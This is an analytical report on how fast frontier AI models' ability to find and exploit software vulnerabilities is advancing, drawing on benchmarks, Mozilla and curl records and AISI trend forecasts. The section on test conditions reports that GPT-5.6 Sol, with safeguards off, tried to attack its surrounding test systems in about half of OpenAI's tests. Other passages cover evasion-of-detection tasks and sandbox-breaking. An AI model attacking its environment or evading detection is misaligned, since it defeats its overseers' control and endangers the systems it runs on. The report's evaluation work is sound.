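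A third benchmark, Anthropic's SCONE-bench, shows a smaller jump. It measures how much simulated money a model can steal from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move digital currency. Cheng and colleagues used 12 contracts whose weaknesses became public after all the models' training data ended, so no model could have memorised the answers. Mythos Preview took $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model. But simulated takings had been doubling every 0.7 months among Anthropic's recent models, so by the months-ahead formula, a 75% lead equals log₂(1.75) × 0.7 months, or less than three weeks of progress. Most of the lead came from Mythos Preview being the only model to exploit all 12 contracts.

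### Epoch AI's index of cyber ability

Most of these comparisons cover only a few models and give no earlier trend for comparison, so they show a large gain but not necessarily a jump. Epoch AI tried to supply the trend by combining about fifteen security benchmarks into one index. The benchmarks range from puzzle-like challenges to attacks on whole simulated networks. Most test exploit development, but one tests only defence.

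Epoch AI first made the scores comparable, for instance by converting counts of completed attack steps into percentages, and adjusted for tasks that no model could complete. ExploitGym estimates that only 60–70% of its flaws allow code execution, so Epoch AI treated 65% as the maximum score. Mythos Preview's 157 successes are 17% of all the tasks but 27% of the achievable ones. Epoch AI then combined the scores using a modified version of the method behind its general capabilities index, plotted each model by date, and compared new models with the linear trend since early 2025.

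Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5, OpenAI's model from the same period, was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Mythos Preview counts as a jump on this measure because even the low end of its interval is ahead of the trend. The size of the jump is much less certain. Three months would be a modest acceleration, while thirteen would put an owner who planned audits around the trend more than a year behind.

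The benchmarks in the index also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Epoch AI traces much of Mythos Preview's lead to ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SCONE-bench and AISI's cyber ranges. The first two both draw on flaws in V8, so a model that is especially good at exploiting JavaScript engines would score higher on both. Anthropic ran its own models on the first three. Only the results from the ranges, in which a model has to carry out a long attack on a simulated network, came from an outside tester.

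Some observers saw no gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, partly because of the mix-up between two Mythos Preview checkpoints and partly because of benchmark saturation. A benchmark can be saturated well below 100%, because some tasks have faulty instructions or cannot be done. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws, Epoch AI found that about 5% of the descriptions were too vague, and it suspected that the highest meaningful score was below even 95%.

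Such a ceiling may have hidden most of the gain made by GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for security work. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports that the model scored 85.6% on CyberGym, against 81.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5. On ExploitGym, where both models were much further from the maximum, GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 25.95%. Someone who looked only at CyberGym would have thought the two models nearly equal. The tests measure different skills, however, so saturation may not fully explain why the gap was larger on ExploitGym.

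### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

Epoch AI published its index in June 2026. The next large gain came that autumn, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular, in cooperation with OpenAI, tested both models on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges that target current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Each challenge gives the model an objective that the testers can verify, and the model may have to discover a zero-day to reach it. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 challenges and GPT-6 Astra solved 86.

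Irregular sorts the challenges by predicted difficulty, but its labels are evidently a poor guide to which ones are hard for a model. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on easy, medium and hard challenges. GPT-6 Astra solved 30% of the medium challenges, double its predecessor's 15%, but it solved 39% of the hard ones. Both models failed in the top tier, called Elite, but since the labels did not separate medium from hard, the Elite label may not mark a firm boundary either.

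GPT-6 Astra also found and exploited several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. One, in a widely used open-source database, let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. Another was in a common browser's JavaScript engine, though Irregular had switched off the part of the browser that would normally contain the damage. A third let a mobile app with read-only access to text messages alter or delete them. Anyone who had checked these products with GPT-5.6 Sol in the same way would have missed flaws that GPT-6 Astra could exploit.

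The table shows some of OpenAI's own comparisons next to Irregular's. Success rates cannot keep doubling, so the fourth column uses odds, the number of successes for each failure. A rise from 50% to 80% quadruples the odds, from 1 to 4.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in odds | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber (real products) | 15% | 38% | 3.5 times | Irregular |
| CyScenarioBench (long, multi-stage attacks) | 27% | 59% | 3.9 times | Irregular |
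| Evasion tasks | 51% | 52% | almost none | Irregular |
| ExploitBench, original | 78.5% | 100% | off the scale | OpenAI |
| ExploitBench, rebuilt from recent flaws | 11.5% | 39.0% | 4.9 times | OpenAI |
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% | 1.7 times | OpenAI |
| SRE-Bench (analysing programs without source code) | 55.9% | 88.0% | 5.8 times | OpenAI |

ExploitBench has two rows because GPT-6 Astra was tested on two versions of it. The model scored 100% on the original, but the flaws in that version were already public, so it may have seen some of the exploits in its training data. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company therefore built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public between June and August 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on it. The drop does not measure how much the model had memorised, because some of the new flaws may not allow code execution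 at all and the original benchmark's scores can include credit for partial progress.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 5.5% on the rebuilt test, a seventh of the new model's score. According to a footnote, the older model kept running out of the 300 turns the benchmark allows, and it scored 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. Against that score, the new model was a little over three times as successful, which on a set of 20 flaws means an average of five or six more exploits. This is still a large improvement, and memorisation is a much less likely explanation for it than for the original score. GPT-6 Astra also discovered and used two zero-days during the test.

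The ExploitGym gain looks small partly because of that benchmark's low ceiling. If only 65% of the tasks are achievable, the odds of success roughly doubled instead of rising by a factor of 1.7. Even after adjusting for this, the gap between the two models varies widely across tests intended to measure exploit development, so any single figure for how much better GPT-6 Astra is would depend mostly on the choice of test.

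Evasion, the skill of avoiding detection, did not improve from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, even though both models failed almost half the time and had room to improve. The other short tasks in the suite left little room, since GPT-5.6 Sol already averaged 94% on simulated network attacks and 85% on finding and exploiting flaws. GPT-6 Astra reached 100% on both. The flat evasion result is mildly reassuring for a company that relies on detecting intruders, but the three categories contain only 22 tasks in total, so the evasion score is based on only a few.

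Comparing a new model only with the same company's previous one can also overstate how far the field has moved. On CyScenarioBench, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27%, below the 36.7% Anthropic had reported for Claude Mythos 5 in June. Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular that scores from different developers on this benchmark are comparable. GPT-6 Astra's odds of success were about 3.9 times those of GPT-5.6 Sol but only about 2.5 times those of Mythos 5, so part of OpenAI's gain was catching up with Anthropic. An owner whose last audit used Mythos 5 therefore had less reason to worry about GPT-6 Astra than one whose last audit used GPT-5.6 Sol.

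### Smaller steps and later models

Many new versions add little. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 two months after Mythos Preview and described it as "only modestly above" the earlier model on cyber tests. The CyScenarioBench score rose from 29.2% to 36.7%, a 1.4-fold gain in odds. The next version, Mythos 5.1, was also a small improvement. Anthropic wrote in its system card, the document that accompanies a release, that it would "meet or exceed" Mythos 5 on the company's internal cyber tests. OpenAI's announcement lists Mythos 5.1 at 30.4% on ExploitGym and Mythos 5 at 28.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol had likewise added little to GPT-5.5 in Irregular's earlier tests.

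Newer models are not always stronger either. Claude Opus 4.8, the model in the Zcash case, came out seven weeks after Mythos Preview but scored 16.6% on CyScenarioBench, not much more than half of Mythos Preview's score. Anthropic sells several lines of models at once, and the Opus line is less capable at this work than the Mythos line. A rule requiring a new audit at every release would therefore lead to many audits that are unlikely to find much. A rule based on measured ability would work better, but someone would have to test each new model first.

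The evidence is thinner for the most recent models. Claude Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November 2026. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5. This test measured finding flaws, not exploiting them, and Opus 5.5 belongs to the weaker line of models. A Mozilla engineer also said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results in searches of Firefox, but those searches were also for finding flaws. METR (2026) judged the model "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", but was assessing its ability to do AI research. None of this establishes how much the model improved at exploit development.

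GPT-6.2 Astra's best-known result is on AISI's Zero Energy range, where it completed all 12 of its runs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 of its runs that were not interrupted by an infrastructure fault, so even a large improvement between the two models would not show up in the number of completed runs.

OpenAI's other November model, GPT-6 Cyber, is a version of GPT-6 Astra tuned for security work. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber built working exploits for 948 known Linux vulnerabilities, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same scaffold. This nearly sixfold increase combines the effects of a new model generation and the security tuning. A fairer comparison is with the previous specialised model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, which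 scored 32.1% on ExploitGym. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, which is about twice the odds of success.

Two of these steps brought large gains, from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview and from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. At least three others brought small ones. Version numbers are an unreliable guide to the size of a gain because they reflect marketing as well as engineering. Mythos 5, for example, has a new whole number but was a modest step. There are far too few cases to estimate how often large gains occur.

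### Test conditions and selective publication

ExploitGym scores for different models are comparable only if the test conditions stayed the same, and they did not always do so. OpenAI's specialised security models scored 39.5% (GPT-5.5-Cyber, in June), 32.1% (GPT-5.6 Cyber) and 48.5% (GPT-6 Cyber). A change in test conditions is a likelier explanation for this pattern than the models getting worse and then much better. For GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, OpenAI removed a six-hour time limit, whereas Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview had stopped after two hours. Scores for Anthropic's models are also hard to compare. Mythos Preview succeeded on 17% of tasks in May, and OpenAI's announcement lists a score of 28.4% for Mythos 5, a surprisingly large rise for models that Anthropic considers only modestly different.

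A long series of results assembled from separate announcements is therefore nearly worthless. The comparisons between pairs of models in this section are more reliable because in most of them one tester ran both models under similar conditions. Even then, the same limit can affect the two models unequally, as the turn limit did on the rebuilt ExploitBench.

A model's behaviour during tests may also affect its benchmark scores. OpenAI built simulated tests from ExploitGym's hardest tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned work. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in about half of the tests, and GPT-6 Astra tried in none. An attempt spent on the wrong target probably counts as a failure, so some of GPT-6 Astra's gain on benchmarks like ExploitGym may come from staying on task, though nobody has published an estimate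 of how much.

Developers also decide which results to publish, and they have reasons to pick flattering ones. A company that sells security tools benefits from reporting a dramatic improvement, and even a warning that a model is dangerous advertises its power. If a developer runs thirty tests and publishes the ten with the biggest gains, the average gain will look too large. This selection probably inflates the size of the two big steps, but it is a less convincing explanation for why they appear at all, because less flattering results were published too. Anthropic called Mythos 5 a modest improvement on these tests, OpenAI published the footnote that halved its most striking ratio, and Irregular's report on GPT-6 Astra includes the flat evasion score. Outside testers found the same large gain in OpenAI's models, though Irregular worked with OpenAI and AISI needed OpenAI to switch off the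 safeguards.

Developers may also keep gains secret. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed on 7 August that tests from the previous few days had raised serious concerns about the unreleased model that would become GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI was under no obvious commercial pressure to publish so early, and another developer might have waited. Public results show when an ability was announced, and the model may have had it weeks or months earlier.

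It is harder to judge how far these gains carry over to well-defended targets. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". But in tests led by OpenAI's own experts, the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into complete exploits, which helped persuade OpenAI to give it the company's highest risk rating, Critical. Both findings may be right, since the targets differed and experts who know a model well can often get more out of it. An owner judging whether their own hardened system is safe should give more weight to the successes, because they prove that such exploits are possible even though one set of testers failed to produce them.

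Most of these figures also describe models with their safeguards switched off or relaxed, which ordinary customers don't get. In OpenAI's tests of whether users can trick a model into giving forbidden help with attacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Someone who depends on the public version might therefore have gained much less from the new model than the benchmarks imply, or even been worse off. The full gain goes to approved security researchers, anyone who defeats the safeguards, and eventually users of open models if those reach the same level.

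## Evidence from finding vulnerabilities: a new ability or a larger search

Software makers fixed vulnerabilities at record rates in 2026. This may be because newer models can find flaws that older ones missed, or because people searched much harder, with more money and better software around the models. The difference matters to anyone relying on an old audit. If effort explains the rise, a longer search with the older model would have found the same flaws, but if ability explains it, no affordable search with that model would have.

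Exploit development has public benchmarks with fixed tasks, but in June 2026 Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code. The evidence is therefore mostly counts of flaws found in real software, which rise with the amount of searching as well as the searcher's skill.

### Mozilla's figures for Firefox

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* contains the best-known comparison. Firefox 148 included fixes for 22 security-sensitive bugs found in a search with Claude Opus 4.6. Two releases later, Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found by an early version of Mythos Preview, about twelve times as many.

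The two searches differed in much more than the model. Anthropic's staff found the 22 vulnerabilities during two weeks in February, according to PPC Land's *The Firefox security harness that fixed 271 bugs no one had found*. Mozilla then built its own search system, which lets a model test suspected bugs and discard those it cannot reproduce. Its engineers refined the system using Opus 4.6 and were running it on many machines at once by the time they got Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both more capable models and much better techniques for using them, but does not estimate how much each contributed.

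Developers had also fixed the 22 bugs from February before the later search. Those probably included some of the easiest to find, so the later search may have been harder. For this reason, the comparison may understate Mythos Preview's ability.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs high-severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. The high-severity share was about the same as for the 22 earlier bugs (66% compared with 64%, or 14 bugs), so the increase was not mainly in minor flaws. But Mozilla bases a high rating on the kind of crash a flaw causes, and generally doesn't build an exploit to confirm that an attacker could use it. In most cases an attacker would need to combine several such flaws to take over the browser.

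Mozilla's figures for April allow a somewhat fairer comparison. It fixed 423 security bugs that month, up from 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. These include the 271 from Mythos Preview and 41 reported by outsiders. The other 111 came in roughly equal parts from Mythos Preview (fixed in other releases), other models in the same search system, and older techniques. Mythos Preview accounted for about 308 bugs in total and the other models for about 37. A ratio of eight to one with the same tools suggests a real difference in ability. However, Mozilla has not published how long each model ran, and a team that has just received a stronger model will probably give it most of the machine time.

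Monthly fixes had already reached 60 to 70 in February and March, before the release with the 271 fixes. Mozilla had tried AI code audits years earlier, with models such as GPT-4, but found that false alarms made them impractical on a large scale. Models have clearly become better at this work since then, but it is much less certain how much of the improvement came with a single version.

### Recorded vulnerabilities and Project Glasswing

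Epoch AI looked for the same effect across 21 notable organisations by counting their high- and critical-severity entries in the CVE list, the standard public register of vulnerabilities. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI expected both figures to grow, because flaws often enter the register some time after discovery.

The rise coincided with both the release of Mythos Preview and a large increase in spending. Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gave selected partners access to the model, came with up to $100 million in model credits. OpenAI's Daybreak programme added to this spending. The timing of the rise therefore doesn't show whether the stronger model or the extra spending mattered.

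Spending could in principle account for the whole rise. If ability had stayed the same, finding 3.6 times as many flaws would have taken at least 3.6 times as much searching, and probably more, since searchers tend to find the easy flaws first. But Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000, so the full $100 million in credits would pay for about 5,000 searches of that size. This is only a rough estimate, because partners may not have used all the credits and also needed staff to check the results.

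Testimony from partners in Anthropic's programme suggests a new ability. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, said Mythos Preview was better than earlier models, and the security firm Palo Alto Networks said frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. But both companies received free credits, and Palo Alto Networks was also talking about OpenAI's models. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models were too. It thought the new model's advantage was more in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better.

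Register counts can also change for administrative reasons. In Firefox 150, three CVE entries covered 316 bugs that Mozilla had found internally. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, explain that Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each internally found memory-safety bug. The same bugs could therefore produce a hundred times as many entries under the new practice. Firefox 159, released on 27 October, had 167 entries, 108 of them high-severity, according to Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026). Comparing that total with the one for Firefox 150 would mostly measure the change in practice.

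Schneier (2026), in *AI Vulnerability Finding*, endorsed a social media comment that 3% of all critical vulnerabilities ever recorded had been discovered in one month. This claim deserves caution because the comment gave no source for the figure, and even an accurate count would not show how much of the increase came from greater ability and how much from greater effort.

### What repeated searches found in curl

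The strongest evidence against a leap in ability comes from curl, a data transfer tool and code library that runs on billions of devices. Its maintainers had used several AI security tools before anyone scanned it with Mythos Preview. Over eight to ten months, those tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes, probably including fixes for a dozen or more vulnerabilities.

In May 2026, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received the results of a Mythos Preview scan that someone else had run for him. The scan covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) reports that his team accepted one, of low severity, and found that three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. The scan also described about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false alarms. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found flaws "to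 any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools, and called the hype around it primarily marketing. He acknowledged that the earlier tools had had easier bugs to find, and that the model might do better on other software.

Curl still contained many vulnerabilities after Mythos Preview scanned it. *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the next release, in June, fixed 18, including one that was 25 years old. Another low-severity flaw, which curl's *CVE-2026-18924* (2026) traces to version 7.44.0, went unreported until August. Both flaws were in the code during the scan. Epoch AI took the scan's result as a sign that earlier AI tools had already found everything in curl that Mythos Preview could have found. But a single scan of unknown length doesn't show that the code was clean or what the model could have found with more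 attempts.

Publicity contributed to the June discoveries. The security firm AISLE (2026), which found six of the 18 vulnerabilities, writes that Stenberg's post about Mythos set off a wave of research on curl. By late May the project was receiving more than one security report a day, double the rate of 2025. In October, Stenberg described "an army of AI-using researchers" who search for similar mistakes whenever the project announces a fix (*Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, 2026). This is direct evidence that the search grew, at least for curl.

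A second round of scans gave different results depending on the system used. On 24 August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security listed no findings. AISLE then ran its own system on the code and filed 29 reports. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) says that curl's team confirmed six of them as low-severity vulnerabilities within days. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of Linux, said he was seeing the same pattern in Linux.

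AISLE sells security software, so it has an interest in showing that its system matters more than the model inside it. But curl's maintainers decided which findings were real, and Stenberg had published the empty results beforehand. The comparison is limited because nobody has disclosed how much computation any of the three systems used, so AISLE may have had better software and expertise, or it may have searched for longer. Its next results suggest that the software matters. After making what it calls important product improvements in late summer, AISLE reviewed curl again and found 18 of the 24 vulnerabilities published with curl's October release.

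The same release fixed the worst curl flaw in a long time. An Anthropic researcher reported it on 15 September using the company's new OSS Scanner service, three weeks after Stenberg's post about the empty results. In rare conditions, the flaw could let a malicious server take control of a program that was uploading data to it, though Stenberg thought a crash far more likely. He rated it high severity, and in May he had noted that curl's previous vulnerability with that rating dated from October 2023.

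It is unclear whether this discovery was due to a better model. Gooding (2026), in *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*, reports that the service uses Mythos and other Claude models, but Stenberg doesn't know exactly which. The service may also have used different tools or searched for longer than the August scans.

By November, OSS Scanner was finding little of importance in curl. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the curl team confirmed five of the 45 vulnerabilities it claimed to have found, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong, with a proposed fix that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. The team had recently raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability, so it might have confirmed more of the 45 earlier in the year.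 By then, curl had 81 confirmed vulnerabilities for the year, according to Stenberg's collected posts, *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*.

curl's record supports the view that tools and persistence matter a great deal, but it does not show that the models stopped improving. Each new search was left with the flaws that earlier ones had missed, so a better model could easily find fewer than its predecessor.

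### Recognising a flaw and finding one

Some sceptics argue that even small models can do what Mythos Preview did. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort isolated the code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to eight cheap models, most of them free to download. All eight detected the 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw, including a model that costs $0.11 per million tokens. One open model fully explained the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw and another partly explained it, but most failed, including one that classed the code as robust.

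Recognising a flaw in isolated code is much easier than finding it in a whole program. Fort gave the models the function to examine and often hints about what to consider. Someone searching an operating system has to choose among many thousands of functions, and can spot some flaws only by reading several distant pieces of code together. A commenter in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the whole-program task to finding a needle in a haystack, and Fort's test to telling a needle from a single straw.

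False alarms are the other difficulty. After publication, Fort gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, three times each. In 12 of the 18 runs the model still reported a vulnerability, and three of the six models did so every time. A model that flags all code as vulnerable will also flag every real flaw, so the perfect score on the original function is weaker evidence of ability than it seems.

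When a model scans a whole program, even a modest rate of false alarms can produce far more false alarms than real findings. Suppose that ten of a program's 10,000 functions contain a flaw, and that a model recognises all ten but also flags 5% of the sound functions. It will produce about 500 false alarms. If it flagged two-thirds of the sound functions, as in Fort's test, it would produce more than 6,600. The rate on ordinary code is probably lower, because the sound functions in that test were repaired versions of flawed ones and looked very much like them.

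Fort accepts most of this. He describes his results as an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search, and argues that a good scaffold can narrow the search and weed out false alarms. AISLE's record supports that argument better than the test of small models does. Before Mythos Preview came out, its system had already found vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including all 12 that the encryption library OpenSSL fixed in one release. Some of those were over 25 years old. AISLE used models from several developers, so the ability to find old flaws in heavily examined software did not begin with Mythos Preview.

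Another firm, Vidoc, tested whether older frontier models could reproduce the OpenBSD flaw. Opus 4.6 succeeded in all three runs and GPT-5.4 in none, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. This weakens the idea that the flaw was beyond every earlier model. But Anthropic had already publicised the flaw, and reproducing a known flaw is easier than discovering it.

### Later models and comparisons on the same code

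Later models have continued to find flaws in Firefox. In November, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Cyber had identified 81 previously undisclosed vulnerabilities there (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*, 2026). That count and the doubled results that a Mozilla engineer reported for Mythos 5.2 suggest ability more strongly than the original 271 did, because Mozilla had by then spent months searching with frontier models. Still, neither figure was reported with a search budget, and some of the flaws may be in new code.

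Linux kernel developers patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month, an even larger total, but there is less information about what caused it. Martin quotes the head of Britain's NCSC, who attributed the growing danger to the scale at which people can now find long-tolerated flaws, not to new kinds of attack. Mozilla and Stenberg agree that AI has so far found familiar kinds of flaws. That fits a larger search, but it doesn't rule out a gain in ability, since a model can become much better at finding them.

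A few tests have run different models on the same code. Anthropic's crash test comes closest to a fair comparison because each model gets the same number of runs. Mythos Preview had a two- to fourfold lead over Opus 4.6 in the lower tiers of that test. In later results from Anthropic's tests on open-source code, cited by Epoch AI, Opus 4.8 triggered a crash 61.5% of the time, Mythos Preview 76.7% and Mythos 5 80%. Mythos Preview's odds of triggering a crash were about twice those of Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5's were only about 1.2 times those of Mythos Preview.

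These results are the best public evidence that newer models are better at finding flaws, but the improvement they show is much smaller than Mozilla's twelvefold difference. If Mythos Preview's advantage over Opus 4.6 on Firefox was also two- to fourfold, effort and better tools would explain the remaining factor of three to six. This is a guess, since the two searches differed so much, but it suggests that both explanations are partly right.

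Anthropic's tests still don't tell an owner everything they would want to know. The company runs them itself and keeps them private. They count crashes, which are not the same as distinct vulnerabilities, and measure some exploitation. Giving each model the same number of runs doesn't guarantee equal budgets, because one model may read and write far more text per run. Irregular's tests came from an outside firm, but a model had to exploit a flaw, not just find it, to score. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of successive models on the same code, with equal budgets and independent checks of every finding.

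### An experiment to separate ability from effort

In such an experiment, each model in a series, such as Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.2, would search the same version of a large program without seeing what the others had found. The code should be recent enough that none of the models could have learned about its flaws in training. Developers would also have to keep the older models available.

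Every model would need the same scaffold and the same dollar budget. Since a scaffold built for one model may handicap another, the testers could repeat the comparison using each model's best available scaffold. They would also need to run several full searches per model to separate real differences from the chance variation that may have affected Echo's comparison.

Testing at one budget would not be enough, because more runs can partly make up for less ability. Suppose an older model finds a particular flaw in one run out of 1,000 and a newer model finds it in one out of 50. To have a 95% chance of finding the flaw, a tester needs about 3,000 runs of the older model but only 150 of the newer one. At $20 a run, roughly what Anthropic paid on OpenBSD, that is $60,000 compared with $3,000. The newer model would seem to have a new ability to a tester with $5,000, but a large company that could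 afford either search would see only a lower price.

The testers should therefore record how many distinct vulnerabilities each model has found as spending on it rises. If the older model eventually catches up, the newer one mainly makes searching cheaper. If the older model stops finding new vulnerabilities while the newer one continues, the newer model can probably find flaws that the older one cannot, at least with those tools.

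Independent experts would then judge every finding without knowing which model had produced it. In curl, claimed vulnerabilities outnumbered confirmed ones by five to one in May and nine to one in November, so counting unchecked claims would favor the model that produces the most false reports. The experts would also have to apply the same standard throughout, unlike curl's maintainers, who raised theirs during the year with good reason.

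Mozilla is well placed to run most of this test. It says swapping one model for another in its search system is trivial, and its engineers already check and rate the findings. It would need to test every model on the same version of Firefox, give each the same budget, and publish each model's results and costs separately.

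## Whether jumps in cyber capability can be forecast

If owners knew when the next large gain in cyber ability would arrive, they could schedule an audit after it. AISI, which tracks how fast that ability grows, cut its estimate of the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 months between November 2025 and February 2026. Within a few months, two new models had exceeded the faster trend.

### How AISI measures a cyber time horizon

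AISI adapts METR's time horizon to security work. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes the method, which has four steps:

1. AISI gives each task in its test suite a human completion time. The tasks ask a model to identify and exploit weaknesses in small, self-contained systems. For over a third of them AISI timed human experts, and for the rest it relies on experts' estimates.
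2. Each model attempts the tasks with a simple scaffold and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.
3. From the success rates on short and long tasks, AISI estimates the length of task that the model would complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the answer was 16 minutes.
4. AISI takes the models that were the most capable of their time and fits an exponential curve to their horizons.

The curve in the last step has the form

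horizon after *t* months = starting horizon × 2^(*t* ÷ *d*)

where *d* is the doubling time in months. AISI calls the curve an imperfect model and says that it is neither a prediction nor a fixed law.

The token limit keeps results comparable over time, but it understates what models can do with more tokens. AISI keeps the limit partly because, without it, recent models succeed at the tasks so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

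### From eight months to 4.7, and then off the trend

The first estimate, from November 2025, was that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models could complete tasks of less than ten minutes in early 2023 and tasks of over an hour by mid-2025, both with a 50% chance of success. AISI called eight months an upper bound, so the actual doubling time could have been shorter.

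In February 2026 AISI estimated 4.7 months. That estimate only covers growth since late 2024, when reasoning models emerged, whereas the earlier figures went back to early 2023. Some of the revision may therefore come from leaving out slower years, so it doesn't mean that progress nearly doubled in speed over one winter.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. Going from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to eight hours takes 4.9 doublings. A rough calculation from that model's release in September 2025 puts an eight-hour horizon around the end of 2028 with a doubling time of eight months, or in late summer 2027 with one of 4.7 months. But by the spring of 2026, Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, every time, within the token limit. GPT-5.5 completed five of the six every time. The calculation overstates the forecast error if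 Sonnet 4.5 was itself below the trend line, but even a generous correction would leave the forecast many months late.

The two models' horizons are much harder to determine. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so the results can't show where a model that passes every task would start to fail. Six tasks are also a small sample. If they were drawn at random from long tasks, solving all six would show with 95% confidence only that a model can solve at least 61% of such tasks, and the horizon requires 80%. AISI has few human timings for these tasks, and it fitted the trend to a small number of models. It concluded that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

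AISI's later results on the Zero Energy range don't settle this. AISI said they showed "a rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026", but a range gives a count of completed attacks, not a doubling time. When AISI published its time horizons, it left its ranges out of the calculation because it had only two.

### The case for smooth forecasting

AISI's estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time at least did not depend on one unusual model. When AISI repeated the calculation leaving out each of the earlier models in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Those values imply growth of 7.6 and 5.3 times over a year, which is close enough for most planning.

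METR's work on software tasks suggests a similar pace. METR originally estimated a doubling time of about seven months, but *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's updated data, puts it at about 3.5 months for more recent models. AISI calculated 4.2 months from METR's results, using frontier models since late 2024 and an 80% success rate. Adding Mythos Preview shortens this only to 4.0 months, though one extra model cannot change such a fit much. Because two separate sets of tasks gave such similar results, there was good reason to trust the trend in February 2026.

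The table shows what each doubling time implies.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time from one-hour to eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times | 24 months |
| Software tasks, METR's original trend | 7 months | 3.3 times | 21 months |
| Cyber tasks, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 14 months |
| Software tasks since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times | 13 months |
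| Software tasks, recent models | 3.5 months | 10.8 times | 10.5 months |

By all five estimates, models improve severalfold in a year, so a three-year audit cycle is too long. The estimates differ by more than a year on when models will go from one-hour to eight-hour tasks.

The omission test shows that no single past model determined the result. But all the models in it came before Mythos Preview and faced the same tasks, so it can't detect a later change or an error in the human times that affects every model alike. AISI's estimate moved by 3.3 months between November and February, several times more than leaving out any one model would have moved it.

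### Why a trend cannot date a particular attack

Suppose the best model has an 80% horizon of two hours, and an attack on a certain product would take a human expert 20 hours. To reach 20 hours, the horizon has to grow tenfold, or 3.3 doublings. At one doubling every 4.7 months, that should take about 16 months.

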